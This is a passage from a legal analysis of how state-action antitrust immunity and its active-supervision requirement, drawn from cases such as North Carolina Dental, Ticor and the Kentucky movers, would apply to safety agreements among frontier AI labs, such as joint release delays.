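Beyond that, Kennedy called the inquiry "flexible and context-dependent". Officials need not manage every detail, but their review must give a realistic assurance that the private conduct promotes state policy and not merely the private party's interests. The law firm Crowell reasonably complained in *Supreme Court Requires "Active State Supervision" over State Regulatory Agency* (2015) that this gave states little idea what would be enough.

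North Carolina's dental statute did not mention teeth whitening, which nobody practised when the statute was passed. Kennedy explained that a clear statute can still leave open how far to restrict a market, and that supervision requires the state to review the policies private parties adopt to fill the gap. An AI statute would probably leave large gaps too, since legislators cannot name in advance every capability that labs might want to hold back.

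### The FTC staff guidance of 2015

State officials asked the FTC what the decision meant for their licensing boards, and its staff published guidance in October 2015. The fullest summary is by another law firm, in Mintz's *FTC Answers the Call for Guidance Regarding Antitrust Compliance*. When the staff judge whether someone has supervised a board's decision, they consider whether the supervisor has done three things:

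1. Obtained the information needed to evaluate the decision, for example by collecting data, holding public hearings, investigating market conditions and reviewing documents.
2. Evaluated the merits of the decision and assessed whether it meets the standards that the legislature set.
3. Issued a written decision that approves, modifies or rejects it and explains why.

*FTC Issues Guidance on Active Supervision of State Regulatory Boards* (Dunlop, Antler and Speiser, 2015) describes the FTC staff's example of adequate supervision, which resembles the North Carolina dispute but ends differently. A board proposes a regulation that only dentists may whiten teeth. The legislature has told a separate agency to review such regulations before they take effect. That agency notifies the people affected and hears them, gathers the information it needs, compares the regulation with the state's policy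 on health and competition, and gives written reasons for its decision. Non-dentists who whiten teeth could still lose their businesses, but through the state's decision rather than the board's.

The staff also gave examples of supervision that fails:

- A state official monitors the board and joins its deliberations but cannot reject a decision that conflicts with state policy.
- A state official has a full vote on the board but, as one member among several, cannot block such a decision.
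- The state attorney general or another official gives the board continuing advice.
- An independent agency has the power to reject decisions, but in practice reads them cursorily and approves them as a matter of routine.
- An agency checks that the board followed the right procedure and never considers the merits, an example that comes from the summary by the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

Putting a state official on the frontier labs' joint safety committee, or having the state's attorney general attend the labs' meetings, would not amount to active supervision unless someone in the state government could also reject the committee's decisions. Either arrangement would cost the state very little, and the official might still learn a great deal.

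Epstein Becker Green explains that a supervisor need not repeat hearings or data collection a licensing board has already done. This helps labs less than it helps licensing boards. North Carolina's dental board had to follow state laws on open meetings and public records, so outsiders could see at least some of what it relied on. A lab's test results are usually private, and the lab has an interest in the outcome, so an agency that accepted the labs' file without checking it would be taking a considerable risk.

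The staff defined market participants broadly enough to include a professional who stops practising in order to serve on a board. If courts took the same view of AI, a researcher on leave from a frontier lab could advise the agency but should not make its decisions. Patterson Belknap's *FTC Provides Guidance on State Regulatory Board Antitrust Liability* adds that market participants might control a board even when outsiders hold most of the seats, if the outsiders routinely defer to them. Agency officials who could not follow the technical argument might easily come to defer to market participants in the same way.

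### How much weight does the guidance have?

The guidance is the opinion of FTC staff and does not bind a court. Dunlop and colleagues note that following it neither guarantees a board immunity nor is required for it. The guidance also concerns licensing boards, not frontier labs.

Even so, its reasoning applies to private companies, because much of it came from cases about them. The staff relied on the requirements in *North Carolina Dental*, which Kennedy had drawn mainly from *Patrick* and *Ticor*, cases about doctors and insurers. The dental board needed supervision because it resembled a private trade association. A group of AI labs is made up of private competitors, so it has no argument that it can do without supervision.

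The Regulatory Review's *Navigating the Terrain of Antitrust Oversight and State Regulation* (2015) described a different concern about the guidance, that the federal government was intruding on state sovereignty. This concern has some force, since an FTC lawyer who tells a state how to run its hearings may not be respecting its right to govern itself. But the FTC staff were describing how a state can show that a policy is its own, and the state can still choose a policy the FTC dislikes.

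The guidance appears to be current in 2026. The FTC withdrew guidelines in December 2024, but those were a separate document on collaborations between competitors. The agency is still interested in the subject, and an official said in June that it had renewed its focus on occupational licensing, according to *US FTC again targeting occupation-licensing barriers, official says* (Wilts, 2026). The FTC has also announced a new guidance programme, which lawyers discuss in Law360's *Contact Lens Rule's Evolution Steers FTC Guidance Program*, and it could revise older documents. Even a formal withdrawal would change little for the labs, because the Supreme Court decisions behind the guidance would still bind the lower courts.

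### Moving companies in Indiana

The FTC had been looking for the same three things since at least 2003. That year it settled a case against an association of about 70 moving companies in Indiana, which had agreed on uniform rates and filed them with the state. The association promised to stop, but it could ask to start again if it could prove state-action immunity. In its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2003), the Commission therefore explained what proof it would want.

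It wanted an adequate factual record, with public notice and a chance to comment. It also wanted a written decision, although it called this "not essential" and would accept a recording that let the public follow the officials' reasoning. The decision had to be accompanied by a specific assessment, in words and numbers, of how the rates met the legislature's standards. Officials should show whether they had independently checked the companies' financial data, and they should periodically review any long-term restraint using current data.

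The FTC left Indiana to choose its own standards. A state could even tell its officials to maximize an industry's profits, but they would then have to assess whether the rates did so. If a legislature has not disavowed consumer welfare as a goal, the FTC expects officials to consider it and to estimate the likely cost to consumers. Indiana's statute mentioned service at the lowest cost, so officials would have had to analyse whether the rates achieved that.

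If legislators drafting an AI statute address only safety and overlook subscribers, the FTC could still argue that the agency had to estimate what subscribers would lose. The Supreme Court has not required such an estimate, but a sensible legislature would specify in the statute how much weight the agency should give to prices and access.

### What Kentucky's officials actually did

Two years later the FTC decided a similar case, *In the Matter of Kentucky Household Goods Carriers Association, Inc*, against an association of about 93 movers. Chairman Majoras (2005) wrote for a unanimous Commission that Kentucky had fallen far short of active supervision.

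Kentucky law required movers' rates to be "just and reasonable" and allowed the state transport agency to hold hearings and set a different rate. It also required the agency to adopt procedures for ascertaining the movers' revenues and costs. In practice, one employee reviewed the rates. He learned why the movers wanted an increase by attending their meetings or talking to their representatives, who told him in general terms that costs had risen. He did not ask for figures on costs, revenues or profits. He relied on his experience, conversations with truckers and publications such as the *Wall Street Journal*, and testified that common sense had made an in-depth study unnecessary.

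In December 1999 the movers asked for a 10 per cent increase on moves within Kentucky because interstate rates had risen by 5 per cent. The employee allowed the increase, although he did not really know how interstate rates were set. The association proposed nine general increases between 1992 and 2002. The opinion gives the size of eight of them, which together would raise a rate by about two thirds. The employee could remember rejecting only one proposed increase.

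The agency had not held a hearing on the joint rates since about 1960. It did not make the movers publish the notices its own regulations required, and it gave no written reasons for letting an increase take effect. The movers pointed out that Kentucky, unlike the states in *Ticor*, had at least done something with each filing, but it had only stamped each one. The association's notes on a 1994 increase include an instruction to take the document to the employee for his "acceptance stamp".

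Majoras did not make any single step mandatory. She accepted that a state might supervise properly without a hearing, and she drew no conclusion from Kentucky's assigning only one person to the job. But she said that officials normally start with some method for judging whether a rate is appropriate, and Kentucky had none. The agency's failure to collect the cost data that the state legislature had called for counted heavily against the state.

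Her opinion also collects examples of supervision that courts and the FTC had accepted. Pennsylvania regulators approved an electricity company's special rates for efficient heating after a hearing, and published their method for assessing such programmes. After inquiries from the legislature and complaints from people not taking part, they investigated the programmes and wrote a report. Oklahoma regulators heard extensive evidence on a utility's request, then authorized a different adjustment from the one it had asked for. In New England, officials compared movers' joint rates with a range derived from rates they had already approved, and suspended any joint rates that looked unreasonable. A record like Oklahoma's is much easier to defend than an unbroken run of approvals, though an agency does not have to reject anything to prove that it is independent.

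After the movers lost before an administrative law judge, Kentucky began asking for some financial reports and making written findings. The movers asked the FTC to wait and see how this worked. The FTC refused because they could not say precisely what information the state would demand or what criteria it would apply. The FTC had taken a similar position on Iowa, which had just given its officials more authority over movers' rates. It said in a Federal Register notice (2003) that a new statute was not enough without actual supervision.

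A new AI agency would have no past decisions to point to when it received its first safety agreement. In the Indiana case, the FTC accepted that a new programme might be in this position and said it would consider how the state had designed the programme and how the agency handled related work. So it would help if, before any lab applied, the agency published its criteria and a list of the evidence it wanted.

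The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, upheld the Kentucky decision in a short, unpublished opinion, *Kentucky Household Goods Carriers Association, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2006). The judges emphasized that the agency had held no hearings, given no notice and published no reasons. They also noted that Kentucky seemed to care little, since the transport agency took almost no part in the trial and the state's attorney general filed a brief supporting the FTC.

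### High-school sports in California

The Northern District of California was far more lenient in *Calhoun v. California Interscholastic Federation*. A former high-school athlete sued the private non-profit that runs high-school sports in the state, alleging that it conspired through its rules to restrict what athletes could earn and where they could play. The judge heard the case in December 2025 and decided which claims could go ahead.

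The judge found no immunity for a rule that let students sell the use of their names and images only if they did not mention or show their school. The legislature had not clearly intended such a ban, so the rule failed the clear articulation condition and supervision did not affect the outcome. The judge did find immunity for the rules that limited the value of athletic awards (to $250 in the regular season, for example) and those that restricted transfers between schools for athletic reasons. These rules met both conditions, although the judge only assumed that the federation needed supervision.

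The evidence of supervision was rather general. California's education department could make the federation change a policy that broke state or federal law, but could not choose its replacement. A department representative sat on the federation's governing council. The federation held open meetings, testified to the legislature and sent it a detailed report every seven years. The judge identified no official who had examined the $250 limit or the transfer rules and decided that they served state policy.

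This is hard to reconcile with *Ticor* or *Patrick*. FTC staff had also advised that a state official's seat on a licensing board is not enough if the official cannot block the board's decisions. Elsewhere in the same order, the judge found that California oversaw the federation but did not control it. That finding was about whether the federation was an arm of the state, which is a separate legal question, but control is also central to active supervision.

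The labs would be unwise to rely on the ruling, though it might interest them because it came from the same federal court where the subscribers in *Buist* sued. One trial judge's order does not bind other trial judges, and public employees made up most of the sports federation's governing body. Executives who answer to shareholders would resemble the state far less.

### Do safety agreements deserve a lighter review?

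The labs could argue, with some support, that courts should demand less supervision of a safety agreement than of a price agreement. In *Ticor*, Kennedy wrote that no antitrust offence is more pernicious than price fixing, and he left some latitude for policies with aims other than uniform prices. In its Indiana analysis, the FTC also read *Ticor* as requiring exceptionally clear evidence of the state's decision because price fixing is so serious. And an agency cannot calculate the right delay for a dangerous model the way it can calculate a mover's profit margin.

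*Patrick* is the main obstacle to the argument for a lighter test. The doctors in Astoria were judging a surgeon, not fixing prices, and the Supreme Court still applied the full test. In *North Carolina Dental*, the Court quoted *Patrick* on medical quality and applied its reasoning "with full force" to dentists who had driven out cheaper competitors in the name of public health. The opinion's list of constant requirements makes no exception for restraints that are not about price. The dental board had no supervision at all, so the case does not show how strictly the Court would have judged modest supervision, but *Patrick* alone makes a lighter test unlikely.

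A promise to hold back new models limits output, so it may not even qualify as a milder kind of restraint. *Calhoun* does not help the labs here either, because the judge was as lenient about the limit on awards, a kind of price cap, as about the transfer rules.

The labs have a better argument about the kind of evidence the agency needs. Majoras wrote that the necessary facts depend partly on the standards the state has set. An agency with a safety standard would have little use for a lab's profit margins unless the statute also required it to protect consumers. The agency would need to know how dangerous the model was and whether the agreement would reduce the danger, and those facts could be much harder to establish than the cost of moving household goods.

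### The file on a safety agreement

Suppose three frontier labs use the same capability evaluation to test whether an AI model can break into computer networks. The labs agree that if a model passes, its developer will not release it for six months, so that network owners have time to fix weaknesses. A state statute allows agreements that reduce the risk of catastrophic harm, and the labs ask the agency to approve this one.

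No court has said what the agency's file should contain. The cases above suggest the following items, some much better supported than others.

| Item in the file | Required or prudent? |
|---|---|
| The exact terms | Required. Officials cannot review the substance of an agreement that they have not seen in full. |
| Evidence of the hazard | Required under this statute, because officials must compare the agreement with the legislature's standard. |
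| Why the labs need to act jointly | Prudent. The cases do not make immunity depend on it. |
| Effects on customers | The FTC expects an estimate unless the legislature has disavowed consumer welfare. The Supreme Court has not required one. |
| Effects on companies outside the agreement | Prudent, unless the statute protects competition or names those companies. |
| Narrower alternatives | Prudent, unless the statute allows only restraints that are necessary. |
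| Duration | Officials must review the length of the delay as one of the terms. Periodic review of a long-lasting agreement is an FTC expectation. |

The agency needs the whole agreement, including any side letters and the rules for deciding whether a model has passed. In the Indiana case, the FTC wanted officials to understand the complex rules surrounding the movers' rates as well as the rates themselves. For instance, an exception that let the labs sell a delayed model to their largest corporate customers could matter more than the choice of a six-month delay.

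The agency should examine evidence of the hazard, not just accept a statement that the labs are seriously worried about hacking. Kentucky's employee made a similar mistake by accepting the movers' word that their costs had gone up. The agency should have the labs' test results and methods, and someone independent of the labs should check at least a sample. It also needs evidence for the six-month period, such as how long network owners usually take to fix a serious weakness. Without that evidence, the agency would be agreeing that hacking is a danger but leaving the labs to decide the length of the period.

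**Joint action.** A lab can lawfully delay its own model, so the agency should ask why each lab does not do so alone. The labs will probably answer that customers would move to a rival, and they should support this with evidence, perhaps from an earlier delay. The FTC could one day review this file in a challenge to the agreement, and Law360 reported that its chair already doubts the companies' sincerity.

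**Customers and outsiders.** Subscribers would wait longer for better models and might pay more for the ones they had. A smaller developer might lose large customers if they began to insist on a test that only the three labs could afford. Kopchik (2016), an FTC attorney, points out in the presentation *"Active Supervision" After NC Dental* that antitrust law treats the exclusion of competitors as a potential source of harm. The labs have little reason to volunteer evidence of either effect, so notice and a hearing are useful even though they are not compulsory. The movers in Kentucky argued that nobody would come to a hearing, but businesses that paid for their employees' moves had complained about price increases.

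The agency could ask whether a less restrictive agreement would be enough, such as a three-month delay or a staged release that gives network owners the model first. According to Mintz, FTC staff advised legislatures in 2015 to let boards restrict competition only when necessary to protect against a credible risk of harm. That was policy advice, not a condition of immunity. But if a legislature makes it a rule, the agency will have to apply it in every case, and failing to do so would hurt the labs' claim to immunity, as missing cost data hurt the Kentucky movers' claim. Each criterion a legislature adds, however sensible, gives the agency more work that it must be able to do.

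**Duration.** If the agreement had no end date, the companies could keep delaying each model by six months for years. By then, network owners might be fixing weaknesses in weeks, or developers outside the agreement might have released equally capable models, and the delay would protect nobody. The agency should set a date to review the evidence again, probably much sooner than a regulator of moving companies would.

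## Must the agency hold a veto, and when must it use it?

A complete file doesn't protect the parties until an official with power over the agreement uses it to reach a decision. In *Patrick*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that officials must "have and exercise" power over the private conduct. A state can meet one of these requirements without the other. Oregon's officials lacked the power, while Wisconsin's had it but hardly used it.

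### What counts as a veto, and as using it

A veto power is legal authority to reject an agreement, or a decision made under it, or to require changes. It must apply to the restraint itself, which is why Oregon's power to revoke a hospital's licence did not help the doctors in *Patrick*. By the same reasoning, the power to fine a frontier lab would probably not be enough if the agency could not strike a clause from the lab's agreement with its rivals.

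The veto also has to be final. California's Director of Consumer Affairs may reject most rules that a licensing board proposes if they would injure the public, but the board can override the Director by a unanimous vote. In an opinion reproduced in the California Board of Occupational Therapy's *Agenda Item 20* (2016), the state's attorney general warned that an override would nullify the supervision and therefore the immunity. A statute that let the labs go ahead over the agency's objection would have the same defect.

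To use its veto power, the agency must reach a decision, which can be an approval. According to the California opinion, it is "safe to say" that the Director has supervised a board after reaching a substantive conclusion on whether the board's action furthers state policy. Kopchik, the FTC attorney, adds that it is not enough to find that a board acted within its legal discretion. So to approve a six-month delay proposed by the labs, the agency would have to conclude that the delay serves the state's policy, not just that six months was a reasonable choice.

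Companies cannot make officials do this work. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ticor*, called it extremely unfair that a company could do exactly the same thing in two states with identical laws, then discover that it was immune in one and owed treble damages in the other. Her complaint was reasonable but did not persuade the majority, so the labs have a strong interest in a procedure under which nothing takes effect until an official has decided.

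### Four roles for the agency

A state could give its agency any of four roles, and they protect the labs to very different degrees.

| What the agency does | Is there a private agreement? | What this does for the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the limit itself | No, if the labs simply obey | They do not need immunity from section 1 for obeying |
| Approves their agreement in writing | Yes | The best basis for immunity, if officials reviewed the substance |
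| Lets their filing take effect by silence | Yes | Little, unless they can prove that officials reviewed it and reached a decision |
| Only receives reports | Yes | No immunity |

### Limits that the government imposes by itself

In June 1980, voters in Berkeley, California, approved a measure that capped the rent on about 23,000 homes at the levels in effect at the end of May. Landlords could then charge more only if a public board allowed it, either through a yearly adjustment for everyone or in response to an individual petition. A group of landlords argued that the measure fixed prices across the city's rental market and therefore conflicted with the Sherman Act.

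In *Fisher v. Berkeley* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted part of the landlords' argument. If the landlords had voluntarily agreed to hold rents steady, wanting to help their tenants would have been no defense. The city's caps would affect the market in much the same way, but the Court upheld them because section 1 of the Sherman Act covers only agreements. A landlord who obeys a law has not agreed to anything with the city or with other landlords. "There is no meeting of the minds here," Justice Marshall wrote. Since there was no agreement, the Court did not need to consider state-action immunity.

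If a state agency ordered every frontier lab to hold back certain models for six months, the labs that complied would likewise not be conspiring. But this is true only to the extent that the agency makes the decision. The Court distinguished Berkeley's caps from "hybrid" restraints, in which the government enforces a choice made by private companies. One example was California's wine pricing in *Midcal*. Another was the Louisiana law in *Schwegmann Bros. v. Calvert Distillers* (1951), which let liquor distributors enforce their minimum prices even against shops that had never agreed to them.

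Berkeley's tenants could trigger enforcement against a landlord, but the rent caps were not hybrid, because the board had complete control over the rents. A lab could presumably also report a rival for breaking the agency's order without making the order hybrid. The situation would be different if the order told the labs to follow whatever threshold their joint committee chose, because the agency would then be enforcing a private decision.

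The Court also warned that a private conspiracy could hide behind an official scheme, even one in which officials seemed to control the prices. It saw no sign of this in Berkeley, where the landlords had brought the suit. The risk would be greater with an AI agency, which would get much of its technical advice from the labs. If three labs had privately agreed on a delay and begun to observe it before they asked the agency to order one, the order would not erase their earlier agreement. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine would generally protect the joint request itself, because it covers joint efforts to persuade the government.

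An order raises the fewest antitrust problems of the four arrangements, but it requires the most from the state, because the legislature must give the agency power to regulate the labs directly and the agency must work out the limit itself.

### Written approval, silence and reports

If the state prefers to let the labs write their own agreement, the safest method is written approval by the agency, as in the FTC staff's teeth-whitening example. The California attorney general described a stronger version in which the board can only advise. It sends the agency a record and a recommendation, perhaps with draft findings, and the agency makes the formal decision. The labs could likewise submit a proposal and let the agency decide whether to adopt it as an order. That would come close to Berkeley's arrangement, although a court would still ask whether the agency had done more than sign the labs'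 draft.

Even a governor's signature may not be enough. In 2016, in response to *North Carolina Dental*, Georgia passed a law under which the governor reviews licensing boards' actions and approves or vetoes them. The law professor Alexander Volokh, in *Antitrust Immunity, State Administrative Law, and the Nature of the State*, thinks this could be active supervision. But he cites a 2019 federal ruling in SmileDirectClub's suit against Georgia's dental board as a sign that a governor's approval without real review might not qualify.

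Treating an agency's silence as approval is much riskier. O'Connor predicted that *Ticor* would probably put an end to the negative option, and Kopchik's slides treat it as inadequate. The decision itself does not quite hold that. The insurers lost because officials had barely reviewed their fees, so an agency that studied a filing closely, recorded its conclusions and then let the deadline pass might still have supervised it. But such an agency could just as easily write "approved", which would give the labs a decision to show a court.

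States often use negative options to prevent delay. Rehnquist's dissent in *Ticor* adds that joint filings leave the agency with fewer filings to read, so it can spend more time on each. A state can keep both advantages by setting a deadline and reversing the default, so that a filing lapses unless the agency approves it in time. A slow agency would then delay the labs, but they would not begin a restraint that nobody had reviewed.

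Reports to an agency with no veto give no immunity, which is why the doctors in *Patrick* could not rely on Oregon's medical board. Reports are still useful to an agency that has a veto, because it may have no other way to find out what the labs do after it approves an agreement.

### Approval before the restraint begins

FTC staff wrote that supervision "must precede implementation" of the restraint. Kopchik's slides on licensing boards also place supervision before a regulation takes effect. The staff cited no case for this rule, and the Supreme Court did not list timing among the constant requirements in *North Carolina Dental*.

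The staff's position is a sensible reading of the Supreme Court's decisions, but the Court has not adopted it as a separate rule. In *Patrick*, the Court stressed that the raisin growers' plan in *Parker* could not take effect until a state board approved it. In *Ticor*, the Court counted it against Wisconsin that a set of fees stayed in force for seven years without the supporting data.

Scholars disagree about when the review must happen, at least when the supervisor is a court. According to Volokh, Einer Elhauge would accept a state court's review only if the court finished it before the restraint took effect. Volokh would also accept a later ruling, as long as it came before the federal court decided the antitrust case. If judges adopted Volokh's view and extended it to agencies, labs that acted on an agreement before the agency reviewed it might still be protected from antitrust liability.

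Labs that begin a joint delay before the agency approves it would be taking a large risk. *Patrick* requires the state to have ultimate control over the conduct that the plaintiff challenges. If the labs began the delay in September and the agency approved it in January, no official would have controlled it during the autumn, and it is hard to see how later approval could change that. A court might hold that the approval protected the labs only from January onwards and leave them to defend the earlier months under ordinary antitrust law. They could still win, since FTC staff point out that conduct without immunity is not necessarily illegal, but they would not have the immunity they wanted for those months.

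The defendants in *Buist* would have this problem if a state now set up a programme and approved the slowdown the subscribers allege. In future agreements, the labs should make their promises conditional on approval and keep competing until it comes. They should also take care during negotiations, because exchanging release plans while drafting a proposal may create a separate antitrust problem.

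### Decisions made after approval

*Patrick* requires officials to review "particular anticompetitive acts". But labs would probably not want to seek approval for every decision, and might prefer to have the agency approve a framework once, then let a joint committee decide which models to delay and for how long. Litigation over the largest settlement with the tobacco industry shows why that arrangement is dangerous.

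In November 1998, five major tobacco companies signed a settlement with representatives of 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The states dropped their lawsuits against the companies, or agreed not to bring any, and the companies promised yearly payments, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ First Amended Complaint*, issued in one of the suits that followed.

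Two wholesalers sued Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds and Brown & Williamson on behalf of a class, arguing that the settlement worked as a cartel because its payment terms discouraged companies from cutting prices to win customers from one another. In *A.D. Bedell Wholesale Company, Inc. v. Philip Morris Incorporated* (2001), the Third Circuit rejected the companies' claim to state-action immunity. According to NAAG, the national association of state attorneys general, the court found that the wholesalers were injured by what the companies did after the settlement took effect, not by anything the states did. It also found that the states had clearly articulated a policy of replacing competition with regulation but did not actively supervise it.

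The states negotiated and signed the tobacco settlement, which is more than an agency does when it approves an agreement that others have written. But they left later decisions on cigarette prices to the manufacturers. If an AI agency approved a framework and then left the labs' committee to run it, the committee's decisions would probably be just as exposed to antitrust challenge.

The tobacco companies won in the end because the Third Circuit held that the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protected the settlement. Frontier labs should not rely on the same defence, because the tobacco companies were negotiating with states that were suing them, while the labs would be making promises to one another. The title insurers in *Ticor* also raised this defence, and the administrative law judge rejected it.

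Other courts have disagreed about whether the tobacco settlement is immune from antitrust law. In *Freedom Holdings v. Spitzer* (2004), a case about related New York statutes, the Second Circuit took the complaint's allegations as true and agreed with the Third Circuit on immunity. McDonald (2016), in *Antitrust Immunity Up in Smoke*, counts five other federal appeals courts that reached the opposite conclusion.

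Part of the disagreement comes from the separate question of whether antitrust law overrides the state's statute. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Fisher*, antitrust law overrides a statute only if the statute requires or authorises conduct that would violate antitrust law in every case, or puts irresistible pressure on someone to break that law. McDonald finds that courts are also confused about whether a company claiming immunity must prove both clear articulation and active supervision. The distinction matters to the labs because an AI statute could survive the *Fisher* test and still leave them without a defence for what they did under it.

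### Regulators that kept deciding

In *TEC Cogeneration v. Florida Power & Light* (1996), by contrast, the Eleventh Circuit held that the utility was immune. The plaintiffs were cogenerators, companies that produce electricity and useful heat together. They complained that the utility refused to carry their power to other sites and paid them too little for the power it bought. Florida's Public Service Commission had made rules for dealings between utilities and cogenerators, held proceedings on transmission and prices, and ruled on contested questions. It kept deciding the matters that the plaintiffs complained about, whereas the tobacco states had approved an arrangement and left the pricing to the companies.

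Kopchik gives another example, *Hoover v. Ronwin* (1984), in which a man who had failed to qualify as a lawyer in Arizona sued members of the state's bar exam committee. He alleged that they had chosen a grading formula to limit the number of lawyers. The committee had discretion over grading, but the state's supreme court had specified the subjects and approved the formula. Only that court could admit anyone to practice. The U.S. Supreme Court found immunity because it treated the decision as the Arizona court's own. An AI agency could divide the work the same way by approving the labs' test in advance and keeping the final decision on each delay.

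Must every small decision go back to the agency? Volokh quotes a leading antitrust treatise by Areeda and Hovenkamp, which puts the burden on the company to show that the agency knew of the particular practice, considered it with enough attention and then approved it. But the guidance that the California Board of Occupational Therapy reprinted allows for acts that involve no discretion. If a statute requires a chauffeur to send in a diploma and a certified check for $500, a board that refuses a licence to someone who sent neither is not restraining trade unreasonably.

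That example concerns a state board carrying out a statute, so it is only an analogy for private labs. But it suggests that if the agency had approved an exact test, a pass mark and a fixed delay, the labs could probably apply them to each new model without asking again. If the labs' committee could change the test, excuse a model from the delay or decide what an ambiguous result meant, the agency should review each of those choices. Many results will be ambiguous, so the agency should expect to review decisions regularly.

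### Can a court supply the missing decision?

People who object to a restraint can often sue in state court, but a state may not be able to rely on its courts in place of agency review. *Patrick* left open whether review by a court could ever be enough, and in *Ticor* it was not.

In 2010 the Texas medical board, which practising doctors dominated, barred doctors from prescribing drugs to patients they had not physically examined. Teladoc, which offered remote consultations, sued under federal antitrust law. After *North Carolina Dental*, Texas conceded that the board needed supervision but argued that its courts provided it, because they could strike down any rule that was arbitrary or contrary to statute. A federal judge rejected the argument in 2015. The board appealed and then withdrew its appeal, so no appeals court ruled on the point.

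Volokh, who wrote a brief in that appeal for himself and 54 other scholars, thinks Texas was plainly wrong. Most statutes leave a board many choices, and a judge normally asks only whether the board picked one that the law allows, so the judge may uphold a rule even if they think it is bad policy. Volokh calls this deference the opposite of active supervision, because no disinterested official has endorsed the restraint.

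Volokh would accept review by a court that decided the merits without deferring to the board. The court must have finished its review, because a possible lawsuit is only potential supervision. If a disinterested state judge has actually endorsed the policy, he sees no reason for a federal court to object that the decision came from the wrong branch of government. State judges already make policy when they develop the law of contracts and accidents, and in many states voters elect them.

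Rebecca Haw Allensworth, whose work Volokh discusses, would not count court review as active supervision for most restraints, partly because the people harmed may lack the money or organisation to sue. Volokh shares this concern and adds that companies may choose not to challenge a rule that keeps prices up for all of them. Both points apply strongly to a safety agreement, because the labs that signed it would have no reason to challenge it and each subscriber would lose too little to justify paying for a lawsuit.

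Some state courts have found active supervision more readily. The North Carolina Bar Association's *Recent Guidance On the ‘State Supervision’ Requirement* reports that the state's business court found that a licensing board's disciplinary action was actively supervised. But a state court's view of federal antitrust law does not bind a federal judge.

A state could avoid many of these objections by requiring the labs to get a court's approval before their agreement takes effect, and by telling the judge to decide the merits afresh. This should satisfy both Volokh and Elhauge. But the judge would then be doing the agency's job, probably with less technical help, and Volokh finds it very hard to imagine courts reviewing heavily factual decisions this way.

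### Urgent decisions

Suppose several labs learn on a Friday that their newest models can find and exploit a flaw in software that hospitals use. They want to jointly suspend access to the models until the hospitals fix the flaw. A hearing next month would come too late, but if the labs agreed privately that night, they would have no antitrust immunity.

None of the Supreme Court's decisions on active supervision involved an emergency. The flexible approach of *North Carolina Dental* gives a state some room to design a faster procedure. One possibility has three steps:

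1. The agency publishes standing criteria in advance. They specify the kinds of danger that justify an urgent limit, the evidence the labs must provide and the longest limit allowed.
2. When the labs apply, an official with power to refuse examines the evidence, decides whether it meets the criteria and issues a short interim order with written reasons. The order might last 14 days.
3. The agency carries out a full review before the order expires. If it does not approve a longer limit by then, the limit ends.

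This would arguably pass, because an official would decide on the particular restraint before it began, and the agency would already have done part of the work when it set the criteria. The interim decision should preferably be an order to the labs rather than an approval of their agreement, so that the labs could also rely on *Fisher*. The short time limit would also help, because it would stop an early decision on thin evidence from becoming permanent.

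The argument against it is that the official would have only a few hours and would depend on what the labs supplied. A court might conclude that the official had simply believed the labs, as Kentucky's employee believed the moving companies. *Ticor* would not help much, because the Court left room there for an infrequent lapse in supervision, not for a procedure that skips substantive review every time. It would be worse if the agency kept extending a 14-day order while it waited for better data, because its record would then start to resemble Wisconsin's.

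If a state let the labs begin at once and notify the agency within two days, the restraint would start before the agency's decision, and later approval might not cover those two days. While waiting for the agency, each lab can lawfully suspend its own model if it decides to do so independently. If the labs promised one another to suspend their models, they would be making the agreement before the agency had reviewed it.

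## How would the test apply to different kinds of safety agreement?

Labs can cooperate on safety in many ways that restrain nobody and that a state need not supervise. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) considered cooperation ranging from sharing information about accidents to halting development together. He doubted that most of it would raise serious antitrust concerns, and thought it possible, perhaps likely, that courts would uphold most of it under the rule of reason. He saw much more antitrust risk in agreements to develop or release less.

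In rising order of risk, labs could share information about threats, adopt common tests, pause when a model fails a test, or agree on a limit that no model may exceed.

### Why safety may fail as a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers*, a code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The Supreme Court ruled against the engineers without deciding whether price competition made their work dangerous. Under the rule of reason, courts consider only whether a restraint helps or harms competition, so a defendant cannot win by showing that competition in its industry is bad for the public.

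That is a serious problem for labs that agree to hold back their models. Their best argument is that companies racing one another will release something dangerous, which is an argument against competition. One antitrust expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel thought the engineers' case arguably rules out weighing safety against lost competition at all. The expert also said that enforcers lack the expertise to weigh the two, and that if they accepted safety as a justification, they would soon face arguments for many other social goals.

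The labs could still argue for a full hearing. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule to limits on televised college football, because teams have to agree on some rules to play at all. Felstead notes that courts may also decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with, and no court has experience with an AI pause. But a full hearing does not guarantee a win, since the NCAA got one and still lost.

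Labs could also argue that safety is part of what they sell. Customers want a model that won't leak their files or help someone break into their network, so cooperation that makes models safer arguably gives them a better product. This argument works well for joint testing, which doesn't limit how much any lab can sell, but badly for a pause, because customers get nothing new until the pause ends and most of the people it protects may not be customers.

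If the labs have state-action immunity, they do not need to win this argument. A legislature can decide that safety matters more than competition in some part of the AI industry, whereas the engineers had no authority to make that decision for their own profession.

### Sharing information about threats

When a lab warns its rivals about a new jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), nobody has promised to sell less or charge more, so there is no obvious restraint. The risk is that the labs might also disclose other information. Felstead mentions release dates and pricing plans, which could help rivals coordinate without a formal agreement. He adds that a lab with access to a competitor's unreleased model might be able to work out some of the competitor's commercial plans from it.

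The labs have been very cautious all the same. One shared concern is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. He said antitrust law had made members conservative even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. The information they might usefully share includes suspicious accounts, the networks those accounts connect from and patterns in their behavior, but not prices or release dates.

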